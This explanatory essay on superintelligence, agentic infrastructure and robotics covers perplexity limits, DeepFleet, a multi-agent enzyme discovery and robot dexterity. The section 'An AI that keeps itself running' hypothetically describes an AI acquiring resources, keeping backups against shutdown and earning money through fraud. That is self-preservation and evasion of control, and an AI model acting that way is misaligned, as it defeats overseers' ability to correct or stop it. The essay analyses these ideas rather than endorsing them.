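Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 is a harder case. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They also cite a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Human specialists had tried for years to prove some of these results and failed.

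Even so, they don't show that AI has passed DeepMind's threshold in mathematics. Human mathematicians never put anything like 300,000 person-years into the Navier–Stokes problem. If 500 of them had worked on it full-time for 25 years, which is surely an overestimate, the total would be 12,500 person-years, or about 4% of that figure.

The threshold also requires reliability, and a list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed. An AI that tried 200 famous open problems, with a 2% chance of solving each, would solve about four. Those solutions would make it one of the greatest mathematicians in history despite a 98% failure rate.

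AI is much weaker outside mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on extremely hard mathematics problems but only 41.4% on office workflows. Genewein and colleagues say current models are still clearly limited in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and nobody has to wait for an experiment or guess what a client wants. Running a hospital has none of these advantages. Superhuman performance in mathematics is some evidence that AI can go far beyond people in other fields, especially those with quick, reliable feedback, but an ASI would also have to be superhuman at work like running a hospital.

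### What a superintelligence couldn't do

An ASI would still have limits on what it could know and do, some of them set by physics. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so no intelligence on Earth could steer a Mars rover around a sudden obstacle. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Today's chips use thousands of times more, so this limit leaves a lot of room for more efficient chips.

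Experiments are a more immediate limit. If researchers want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, and no simulation is accurate enough to predict the result, the trial takes five years. No AI could finish it ten times faster than people, as DeepMind's threshold requires. The speed requirement makes sense only if it applies to the thinking part of a task, or if "virtually all tasks" excludes much of medicine, agriculture and engineering. Moving matter also takes time and energy, however good the design is.

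An ASI would also have incomplete information. Small errors in weather measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

Mathematics sets limits too. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Other problems seem to require an impractical amount of computation. A salesman who has to visit 60 cities and return home has about $7 \times 10^{79}$ possible routes, too many to check one by one. But limits of this kind are often less restrictive than they look, because they apply to the worst cases. People have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities with methods that rule out most of the possibilities.

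Even a theoretically perfect intelligence would have weaknesses. AIXI is a hypothetical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It starts by treating every computable world as possible, with simpler ones more likely, and updates its beliefs as it observes more. No computer can run AIXI exactly. And although it does best on average, an agent that happened to start with the right guess about a particular world would beat it there.

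It is still hard to predict what an ASI could do. Genewein and colleagues say we can't tell from the known limits whether it could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. A forecaster who expects a cure for ageing soon after ASI is also making a claim about biology.

### How to measure ability above human level

DeepMind's threshold is clear enough to reason about, but nobody could use it as a test. At $100,000 per person-year, the human side of the comparison would cost $30 billion and take ten years for a single problem. The experts would also have to work without knowledge of anything invented since 2010.

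Ordinary tests stop being informative for simpler reasons. A percentile can't go above 100, so Morris and colleagues' top level, better than all humans, covers both an AI that barely beats the best people and one that far surpasses them. Benchmarks also run out of hard questions, and although people can write harder ones for a while, eventually they may not know the answers.

The problem is worse when people have to judge quality. If an AI writes a plan to reform a country's health service, experts can spot serious mistakes, but they may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from one that is just better than their own. They might mark down the brilliant plan because they don't understand it.

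Researchers can sometimes compare superhuman systems without relying on human judgement, though. Chess programs have been far better than people for decades, but researchers can still rank them by having them play each other. The Elo system converts the results into ratings with no upper limit, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. Similar methods could work wherever there is an unambiguous result, such as a checked proof, a working program or a forecast that comes true.

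### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Measuring perplexity requires no human judges. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He regards training better predictors as the main source of AI's progress.

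A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the test, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$, and a lower value is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

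The table shows some of Pachocki's figures, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into a typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
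| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on test text from the company's own codebase. They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

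Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Their limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

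Perplexity is an awkward way to measure how far AI has surpassed people, because the scale has no useful mark for human level. Language models could predict the next token better than people long before they could do most people's jobs. Scores are also hard to translate into practical abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. The lowest possible score is also unknown, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. Nobody can therefore say how close to perfect the best models are.

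Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and he stresses that it reflects only the first stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning later teaches the model to solve problems and write working code, but has no effect on pretraining loss.

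A limit on perplexity would hardly have affected the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over part of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI rose from 27% to 57%. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities.

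Such a limit could even change companies' behaviour for the worse. Kaplan expects it to push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods during the limit, then use them all at once when it ended.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that companies could also game the measure. In an extreme example, a company builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this at once but might miss a subtler trick. Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman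 AI researchers through further training alone, and that these researchers could then build smarter AIs under the same perplexity limit.

They support the proposal anyway, because a limit that companies can partly evade would still slow them down and could be improved later. That seems reasonable for a safety measure, but it doesn't make perplexity a good test of superintelligence. Comparisons across companies are especially difficult, because models that divide text into different tokens get scores that aren't directly comparable. Perplexity is most useful for tracking one company's progress on the same test, where it shows a striking acceleration.

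### The word in politics and business

Politicians and companies often use "superintelligence" much more loosely. In September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order to rebrand AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) also describes the order as an official renaming of AI. The new name doesn't depend on a system's ability, so it could apply to a chatbot that helps with tax forms.

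Meta has had a division called Superintelligence Labs since 2025, a name that describes its ambition more than its products. OpenAI's April document treats the transition to superintelligence as already begun. A forecasting question about when a government or company will announce superintelligence could therefore resolve years before any AI meets Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's, unless the written conditions for resolving it specify what the AI must be able to do.

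## What does an AI need besides intelligence in order to act?

Besides intelligence, an AI needs computers to run on, software that gives it memory and tools, permission to act, and a way to work with other agents. For physical work it also needs sensors and machines, along with the factories and workshops that build and repair them. A superintelligence would need these as much as a chatbot does, though it might be better at getting them.

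Suppose a hospital puts an AI in charge of its heating. The table shows what each layer of agentic infrastructure gives the AI, and what happens if only that layer is missing.

| Layer | What it supplies | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Speed and extra copies | The AI finishes the morning's heating plan at noon |
| Harness and memory | Notes, past results, a routine for checking work | It diagnoses the same boiler fault every cold morning |
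| Tools and accounts | Weather data, fault records, a way to buy parts | It guesses the forecast and can't order a pump |
| Permissions and identity | Authority that others can check | The supplier rejects its order |
| Coordination | Messages and plans shared with other agents | It heats a ward while the ventilation AI cools it |
| Sensors and actuators | Thermometers, valves, pumps | It can only advise the caretaker |
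| Plant | New machines, spare parts, repairs | The heating fails when the valves wear out |

### From computing power to spare parts

Computing power determines how many copies of a model can run and how fast they work, and the models also need it to run other programs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had its Claude models design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the models had up to 12,500 hours of time on Nvidia H100 chips in a 48-hour session. Providing that much time in 48 hours takes about 260 chips running nonstop, while a single chip would need 17 months. Claude chose where on each target to bind, then ran existing open-source programs to design and screen the proteins. Outside firms still had to make and test them, which took weeks.

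A better harness can improve results without any change to the model, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Hu (2026) put a second harness around three coding agents that already had one. The outer harness sends an agent through loops of planning, coding and testing, keeps a history of each version, and has the result evaluated separately from the agent's own tests. After three loops, scores on software benchmarks were on average 52% higher than with the original harness alone, equivalent to a rise from 40 to about 61. Some of that gain may come from the extra computing time the loops use. One agent built a playable shooting game with a storyline and sound over several days and more than 70 loops. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) also reports that earlier work on harnesses and design instructions raised Claude's performance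 well above its baseline.

Tools can matter as much. Anthropic describes a test in which several agents, including Claude and GPT, had to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers gave them gget virus, a program that runs a given search the same way every time. Companies now sell large sets of tools together for this reason. Anthropic's Claude Science connects its models to more than 60 scientific databases and services, according to R&D World.

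An agent with access to a tool may still lack the authority to use it. AI agents are not legal entities, so a supplier that receives an order from one needs to know who will pay. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public, as long as a court could trace it. They also propose certificates that list what an agent may do and which tools it can access. Other agents could refuse to deal with an agent that had no certificate, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites.

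Chan and colleagues also propose oversight layers, which let a manager step in before an agent acts, and rollbacks, which undo what it has done. An employer can easily reverse a mistaken pay rise in a database, but rollbacks are much less useful for physical actions because software can't undo damage such as a burst pipe.

Coordination depends on shared standards. If 20 kinds of agent each need a custom connection to each of 50 tools, developers have to build 1,000 connections. With a common standard, they need only one for each agent and each tool, or 70 in total. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes both the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other. The distinction between tools and agents is blurry, since, as *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) points out, a tool is like an agent with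 little autonomy.

A communication standard is useless until both sides adopt it, as Chan and colleagues note, but oversight layers and rollbacks help even if only one company has them. Their "agent infrastructure" covers roughly the permissions and coordination layers in the table, and only for digital work, so all of it could be built without adding chips, valves or robots.

Sensors and actuators connect an AI to the physical world, and they wear out. Amazon says its highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering roles. If the average robot lasted ten years, a fleet of a million would need 100,000 replacements a year, or about 270 a day, to stay the same size.

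### A million robots without general intelligence

An AI can have a lot of infrastructure and very little general ability. Amazon entered robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, for $775 million, according to The Robot Report. In 2025 its fleet reached one million robots across more than 300 sites. Tom's Hardware reported in *Amazon just deployed its one-millionth robot in its warehouses* that the robots would soon outnumber the people working alongside them.

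The software that runs the warehouse robots mostly controls traffic. Some robots carry shelves to workstations, where a worker takes out or adds items, and others carry packages to the right chute. The Amazon Robotics paper *DeepFleet* (2025) represents a warehouse floor as a network of locations joined by permitted moves. At each step, a robot can move forward, turn, load or unload, or wait.

Finding a short route for one robot is easy, but other robots often block it. Four robots around a square can each wait for the next one to move, so none ever does. A short delay in one aisle can also spread backwards, like a motorway traffic jam. Planning all the moves together by brute force quickly becomes impossible. If each robot has five options, ten robots have about 10 million combinations for a single step, and a thousand robots have about $10^{699}$.

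DeepFleet is a set of models trained on records of real robots to predict how robot traffic develops. The most accurate version predicts one robot's next action from its recent moves, its 30 nearest neighbours, and the nearby locations and objects. A simple simulator carries out the predicted actions one robot at a time and makes a robot wait if another has already reserved the space. Repeating this for every robot gives a forecast of the whole floor.

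Amazon's researchers tested the models on seven warehouse floors, over seven days of data that they had kept out of training. For each sample, the models forecast the next 60 seconds. One measure was the share of travel time that robots lose to traffic:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{t_{\text{actual}} - t_{\text{free}}}{t_{\text{actual}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{actual}}$ is the time the trips took, and $t_{\text{free}}$ is the time they would have taken if robots could pass through each other. The best model's forecast of this share was off by 3.4%. For a true delay of 20%, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

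That model has 97 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,800 times as many. The largest DeepFleet model, with 900 million, did worst. It treated the floor as an image, with each robot as a pixel, and its forecasts had robots jumping across the warehouse. The models also had different amounts of training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that a design suited to the problem can matter more than size.

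Amazon says DeepFleet will cut its fleet's travel time by 10%, which would be a large gain. If traffic delays account for 20% of travel time, the software would have to eliminate half of them, unless it also found shorter routes. If robots did nothing but travel, the fleet could make about 11% more trips, equivalent to adding 110,000 robots. The real benefit would be smaller because robots also load, wait and charge. The evidence for the 10% figure is thin. Amazon's announcement doesn't explain how it calculated the figure, and the paper tests how well the models predict traffic, not how much they reduce it.

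Frontier language models have the opposite profile. GPT-6 Astra can prove theorems, draft contracts and write software, none of which DeepFleet can do, but it controls no comparable fleet. Amazon might benefit more from using Astra to improve the routing software than to route the robots, since a small specialised model can choose among a few simple moves much more cheaply. Whether general ability carries over to controlling a robot's body is a separate question.

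### "Powerful AI" and its millions of copies

Some definitions combine ability with infrastructure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its main requirements belong to different layers:

- **Ability:** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks.
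- **Tools:** It has everything a person working remotely would have, including a keyboard, video and internet access.
- **Actuators:** It has no body, but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- **Computing power:** It can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei summarises powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", so his definition requires enough computers to run many copies of a model. If a developer could run only one copy of a model with all the required abilities, the model would not count as powerful AI until the developer had more computers, although it would be just as intelligent before then. Amodei expects developers to have enough computers already, because they can reuse the ones that trained the model.

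The word "existing" makes the definition much easier to meet than one that requires robot factories, but it also leaves the AI dependent on the machines that already exist. If a million copies each design one experiment a day and the world's automated laboratories can run only 10,000 a day, 99% of the designs never get tested. Adding more copies would only lengthen the queue, though smarter copies might choose better experiments. Faster thinking doesn't remove the bottleneck either. If a copy thinks 100 times as fast as a person, waiting one day for a result uses up as much thinking time as a person has in 100 days.

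In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might arrive in as little as one to two years, according to Fortune (2026). He was forecasting a very large remote workforce with some use of other people's machines, not factories run by robots.

A short commentary, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, said that AI was making good progress with digital tools but still faced significant obstacles in superhuman ability, long-term autonomy and the coordination of many copies. Coordination already looks like less of an obstacle than it did then.

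### What about 950 agents can do

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude Mythos 5 had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents were looking for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They had a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins to search.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* explains why the number of agents mattered. Ordinary software can search a database of billions of entries, but only for features somebody has specified in advance. A human expert can notice something nobody thought to look for, but can't read that many entries. Such databases double in size about every four years, faster than the supply of experts grows.

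*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that started from one research brief and ran for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and did each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 949 sessions, they found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to review. At an hour per item, an expert would have needed almost two working years to examine all the candidate families, compared with 19 hours to read the reports.

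The agents used 215.6 million tokens. A single copy processing 50 tokens a second would need about 50 days to get through that many. At that rate, an average of only 56 copies would have been working at any moment, so the 950 agents did not necessarily all run at once. The true average could be lower, since models read text much faster than they write it.

More copies also make a lucky find more likely. The discovery came from a side path, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. If each session has a probability $p$ of noticing something like this, and the sessions are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ sessions does so is

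$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose $p$, the chance that a single session succeeds, is 1 in 500. One session would almost certainly find nothing, but 949 sessions would have an 85% chance of at least one success. How capable the model looked would therefore depend on how many sessions were run. But if the model could never recognise the pattern, $p$ would be zero and more copies wouldn't help. Yoon and colleagues traced the discovery to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, so the model already had the relevant ability, and running many copies made it more likely that one would succeed.

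They could not multiply laboratory work in the same way. Anthropic's scientists did the experiments, which showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. The scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that this way of doing biology required the company to build its own laboratory.

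The discovery's independence is also disputed. A University of Copenhagen expert said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. If the Copenhagen work influenced the search, the run would be weaker evidence of originality, but it would still show how much data many copies of Claude can process in a day.

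### An AI that keeps itself running

Hendrycks and colleagues define Self-Sustaining AI as an AI that can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". They list it separately from AGI and say it could arrive before or after AGI. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence.

On a loose reading, the AI could rely entirely on the human economy. If it ran on eight chips rented at $2 an hour each, it would have to earn $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year, and keep backups in case someone shut it down. It might earn the money through a narrow skill, such as online fraud, without being good at physics or poetry. Even simple computer worms can do some of this. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, took over millions of computers, blocked security updates and was still spreading years later, although it had no general intelligence.

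On a stricter reading, "indefinitely" means that the AI could keep running even if people stopped selling it things. Because chips fail and power stations need fuel and repairs, the AI would then need every layer of infrastructure, including the factories that make new machines. This is close to Cotra's idea of a self-sufficient AI population. The loose version could arrive before AGI and the strict one long after it, so forecasters need to specify whether a Self-Sustaining AI can rely on human suppliers.

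An AGI could also fail to meet the definition because its developer deliberately restricts it. A company might give a model no bank account, no way to copy itself and no control over its off switch. As long as those restrictions held, the model would not be self-sustaining, however intelligent it was.

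## Could an AGI operate robots?

An AGI could probably learn to operate many kinds of robot, but being good at office work would not be enough by itself. As of late 2026, general-purpose models can direct a robot around a room and work out what it should do there, but they still handle soft or awkward objects very badly.

### From remote work to robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made a detailed case that control of robots comes with general cognitive ability. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reasons roughly as follows:

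1. People already operate machines from a distance. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles, and performed surgery. Operating a machine can therefore be a remote job.
2. An AI that can do every remote job can do this one too, or learn to.
3. If a person at the controls can get skilled work out of a machine, the machine is physically capable of that work and lacks only a good enough operator.

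An AGI connected to existing types of machine could then do a lot of skilled physical work.

Nobody disputes that people operate machines remotely, and the claim about hardware is also well supported. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. More recently, an operator in a VR headset used NEO, a humanoid robot made by 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Demonstrations like this show only the minimum the hardware can do, because awkward controls make any machine look clumsier than it is. But they mostly show light household work done slowly, so they don't establish that a humanoid could replace a pipe fitter.

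The argument therefore depends mainly on whether an AI that can do other remote jobs could also learn to operate machines.

### Is the conclusion already in the definition?

If "every remote job" includes driving a crane from a control room, Binder's claim is true by definition. An AI that wrote excellent legal briefs but could not operate the crane would not yet be an AGI. But this definition postpones AGI until AI can control such machines, so it gives no reason to expect capable robots soon after AI masters office work. Sexton (2025) notes in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* that some researchers go further and treat AI that learns through a body as a necessary part of AGI. That requirement also settles the question by definition, and is unhelpful for the same reason.

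Under METR's looser definition, which allows for a few gaps, the conclusion doesn't follow. Very few remote workers operate machines, so an AI could qualify without being able to operate one.

Binder accepts that it is logically possible for an AI to do all the paperwork and none of the machine operation, but thinks the technology is unlikely to develop that way. Binder lists real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning as skills that remote work as a whole already requires. Mechanical engineers, for example, have to picture how parts fit together, and animators have to know how bodies move. An AI with those skills would learn to operate an unfamiliar machine much as a person does, becoming passable within hours and proficient within months.

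The argument depends mostly on this claim about which skills go together. The claim is plausible for spatial reasoning and physical prediction, but weaker for real-time control, because hardly any office job requires a correction every hundredth of a second. The comparison with a new operator is also a little generous, because a model trained mostly on text and images lacks a trainee crane driver's decades of experience moving a body around, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge.

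Some evidence suggests that the skills go together. GPT-6 Astra was much better than earlier models at spatial reasoning, and OpenAI showed it building 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five rounds the results were astonishingly good, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). This was a single demonstration, and painting is a forgiving task because a slightly misplaced brushstroke doesn't ruin the result.

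### How much of the work needs hands?

In July 2026, Binder also estimated how much physical skill an economy would need if it were devoted solely to building more of itself. The estimate starts from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, which Binder also uses to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. Chips and robots replace the workers. The remaining economy is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry, with almost no waiters, doctors or teachers.

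Binder then used O*NET, a US database of what people do in their jobs, to split each remaining occupation into activities. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

| Kind of task | Share of the work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | About 53% | Recording data, ordering materials |
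| Operating machines | 6% | Driving a truck or a crane |
| Perception | 8% | Reading a gauge, measuring a part |
| Manual work in factories | About 16% | Fitting components together |
| Manual work in the field | About 11% | Bolting a steel frame |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Replacing a valve behind a cabinet |

The three manual categories add up to 33%. Factory jobs make up 50% of that share, field jobs 32%, and installation and repair 18%.

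Factories should be the easiest places to automate because their owners control the building, the lighting and the flow of parts. Setting up a robot arm for a new task can cost several times as much as the arm, so companies use arms mainly for work that rarely changes. An AGI could set up the arms and handle exceptions. One task that remains hard to automate is assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and appliances. Machines can cut, strip and tape the wires, but no machine can lay out a whole harness, because cables bend in ways that are hard to predict.

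Field work is less predictable because mud, wind and uneven ground vary from day to day. Construction workers still tie steel reinforcement, join buried pipes, and catch and align hanging beams. But most of this work needs little precision, the pieces are large, and machines already supply the force. Binder thinks new kinds of construction robot would take only ordinary engineering, and that nobody has built them because no controller was capable enough to run them.

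Repair is the hardest of the three. Every breakdown is different, and a mechanic often has to reach into a cramped space and find a connector by feel. Owners could avoid some of this work by swapping whole modules and repairing the broken ones on a bench, as airlines do with aircraft parts. That works better for new equipment than for a 40-year-old pumping station.

The percentages are rougher than they look, mainly because Binder counts activities rather than hours. Suppose O*NET lists ten activities for pipe fitters, five of them are desk work, and the desk work takes one hour of an eight-hour day. Binder would count half of the job as needing no body, even though seven of the eight hours require one. Many people in heavy industry spend little of their day on paperwork, so the true manual share is probably well above a third.

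The sorting also involves a lot of judgement. Binder did not grade the construction tasks one by one, which he says would be the rigorous approach. A small share of the work can also stop the rest, since a factory that is 94% automated still shuts down if nobody can replace a burst hose. Binder answers that people could keep doing the hardest tasks for years, with AI directing them. That makes the transition easier, but it is a different claim from saying that an AGI could operate the robots for every task.

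### Touch and the human hand

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is much more pessimistic about humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that they won't learn to use their hands well, despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars investors are spending to train them.

His main reason is touch. A human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla and the robotics company Figure train their humanoids on videos of people doing tasks, but a video of someone tightening a nut doesn't record how hard the fingers press or when the thread catches. Developers trained earlier AI systems on huge collections of speech and images, but Fortune adds that they have no similar tradition of collecting touch data.

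Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but doubts that most work needs a hand that good. Some amputees farm and weld with what Binder describes as two rigid fingers on a cable. People with numb fingertips become clumsy, but they can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it, and those with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight. A robot doesn't have to hold a drill as a person does, because an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm.

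The amputees' example is good evidence that skilled work doesn't require sensitive fingers. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the amputees have human brains and can feel the cable pull on their shoulders. It shows that a very good controller can do skilled work with a crude gripper, but not how good a controller an AGI would be.

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini Robotics 2, its robot model from July 2026, offer some evidence that Brooks is right about robot hands so far and that simple grippers can do precise work without them, as Binder argues. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a simple two-fingered gripper succeeded in 89.6% of attempts at precise insertion, while a five-fingered hand succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task with a ziplock bag and 36% at a screwing task. The tasks differ, so the gap isn't purely due to the hands, but DeepMind itself calls manipulation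 with several fingers "challenging".

Brooks and Binder disagree less about the long run than their conclusions suggest. Brooks expects many humanoid robots within 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people. Binder doesn't expect robots to resemble people either, and concedes that an attempt to automate everything today would fail on a few per cent of tasks, especially work done by touch, without seeing.

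### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts well and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard because we are not especially good at it.

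If the pattern still holds, success at mathematics or law tells us little about success at laundry.

But Moravec was describing hand-written programs, and developers have since avoided much of the problem by training neural networks on examples. Neural networks learned to recognise cats this way, although programmers had never managed to write down rules for it. Binder argues that the methods that worked for language and vision are now working for movement, and points to robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. So although the paradox gives no reason to think that machines can't learn to control robots, it is a reason to doubt that an AI will be able to do so just because it can reason.

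### Slow models and fast robots

Large models are also too slow to control a robot's joints directly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that real-time control of the legged robots they tested takes about 83 commands a second. Language models working without extra reasoning produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so a robot that tripped would fall before the model responded.

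Engineers get round this by having a large model plan the actions and a smaller, faster network move the joints, much as people decide to pick up a cup without thinking about each finger. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports that a Stanford team connected GPT-6 to a humanoid in this way, with separate controllers for navigation, grasping and whole-body movement. Binder expects such combinations to keep improving, and adds that an AI running many times faster than a person might not need them.

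Slow responses are only part of the difficulty. Berman and colleagues paused their simulation while each model generated its answer, so response time didn't matter, but no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The models did better when they could write a control program in advance, which let some of them keep a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

The small, fast controller is part of the robot's agentic infrastructure, since it lies outside the general model. An AGI that needed one would be a bit like a driver who needs power steering. Someone has to train the controller for each new kind of body, so anyone who forecasts that robots will arrive with AGI is also assuming that this training will go well. An AGI might do the training itself. In Berman and colleagues' tests, the best models at this, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, could train fairly competent movement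 controllers in four hours, though not for everything a humanoid has to do.

### Where would the training data come from?

Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written. There is no comparable record of what robots have sensed and done, and a physical robot can collect new data only in real time.

Simulation is one way to get more training data. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the robotics company Skild trained its S1 model on more than 140 years of simulated football before it played with a real ball. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed could get through 140 years in about seven weeks. S1 still began with drills based on human movements, so simulation did not entirely replace human examples.

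Simulators are also least accurate for the tasks robots most need to practice. They can calculate how a rigid box falls much more easily than how a wet towel folds or how a plug feels as it slides into a socket. A robot trained on a slightly inaccurate simulation of a towel may fail with a real one.

Binder replies that most hand skills are short. A grasp takes a second or two, so a few hundred robot arms could practise millions of them without completing millions of jobs. If each attempt took ten seconds, 500 arms working around the clock would make about 4.3 million attempts a day. This is a good answer for picking things up but less convincing for rare problems, such as a pipe that bursts once in ten years. Sexton points out that self-driving cars had the same trouble, because unusual situations are common over the lifetime of a vehicle.

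### General-purpose models at the controls

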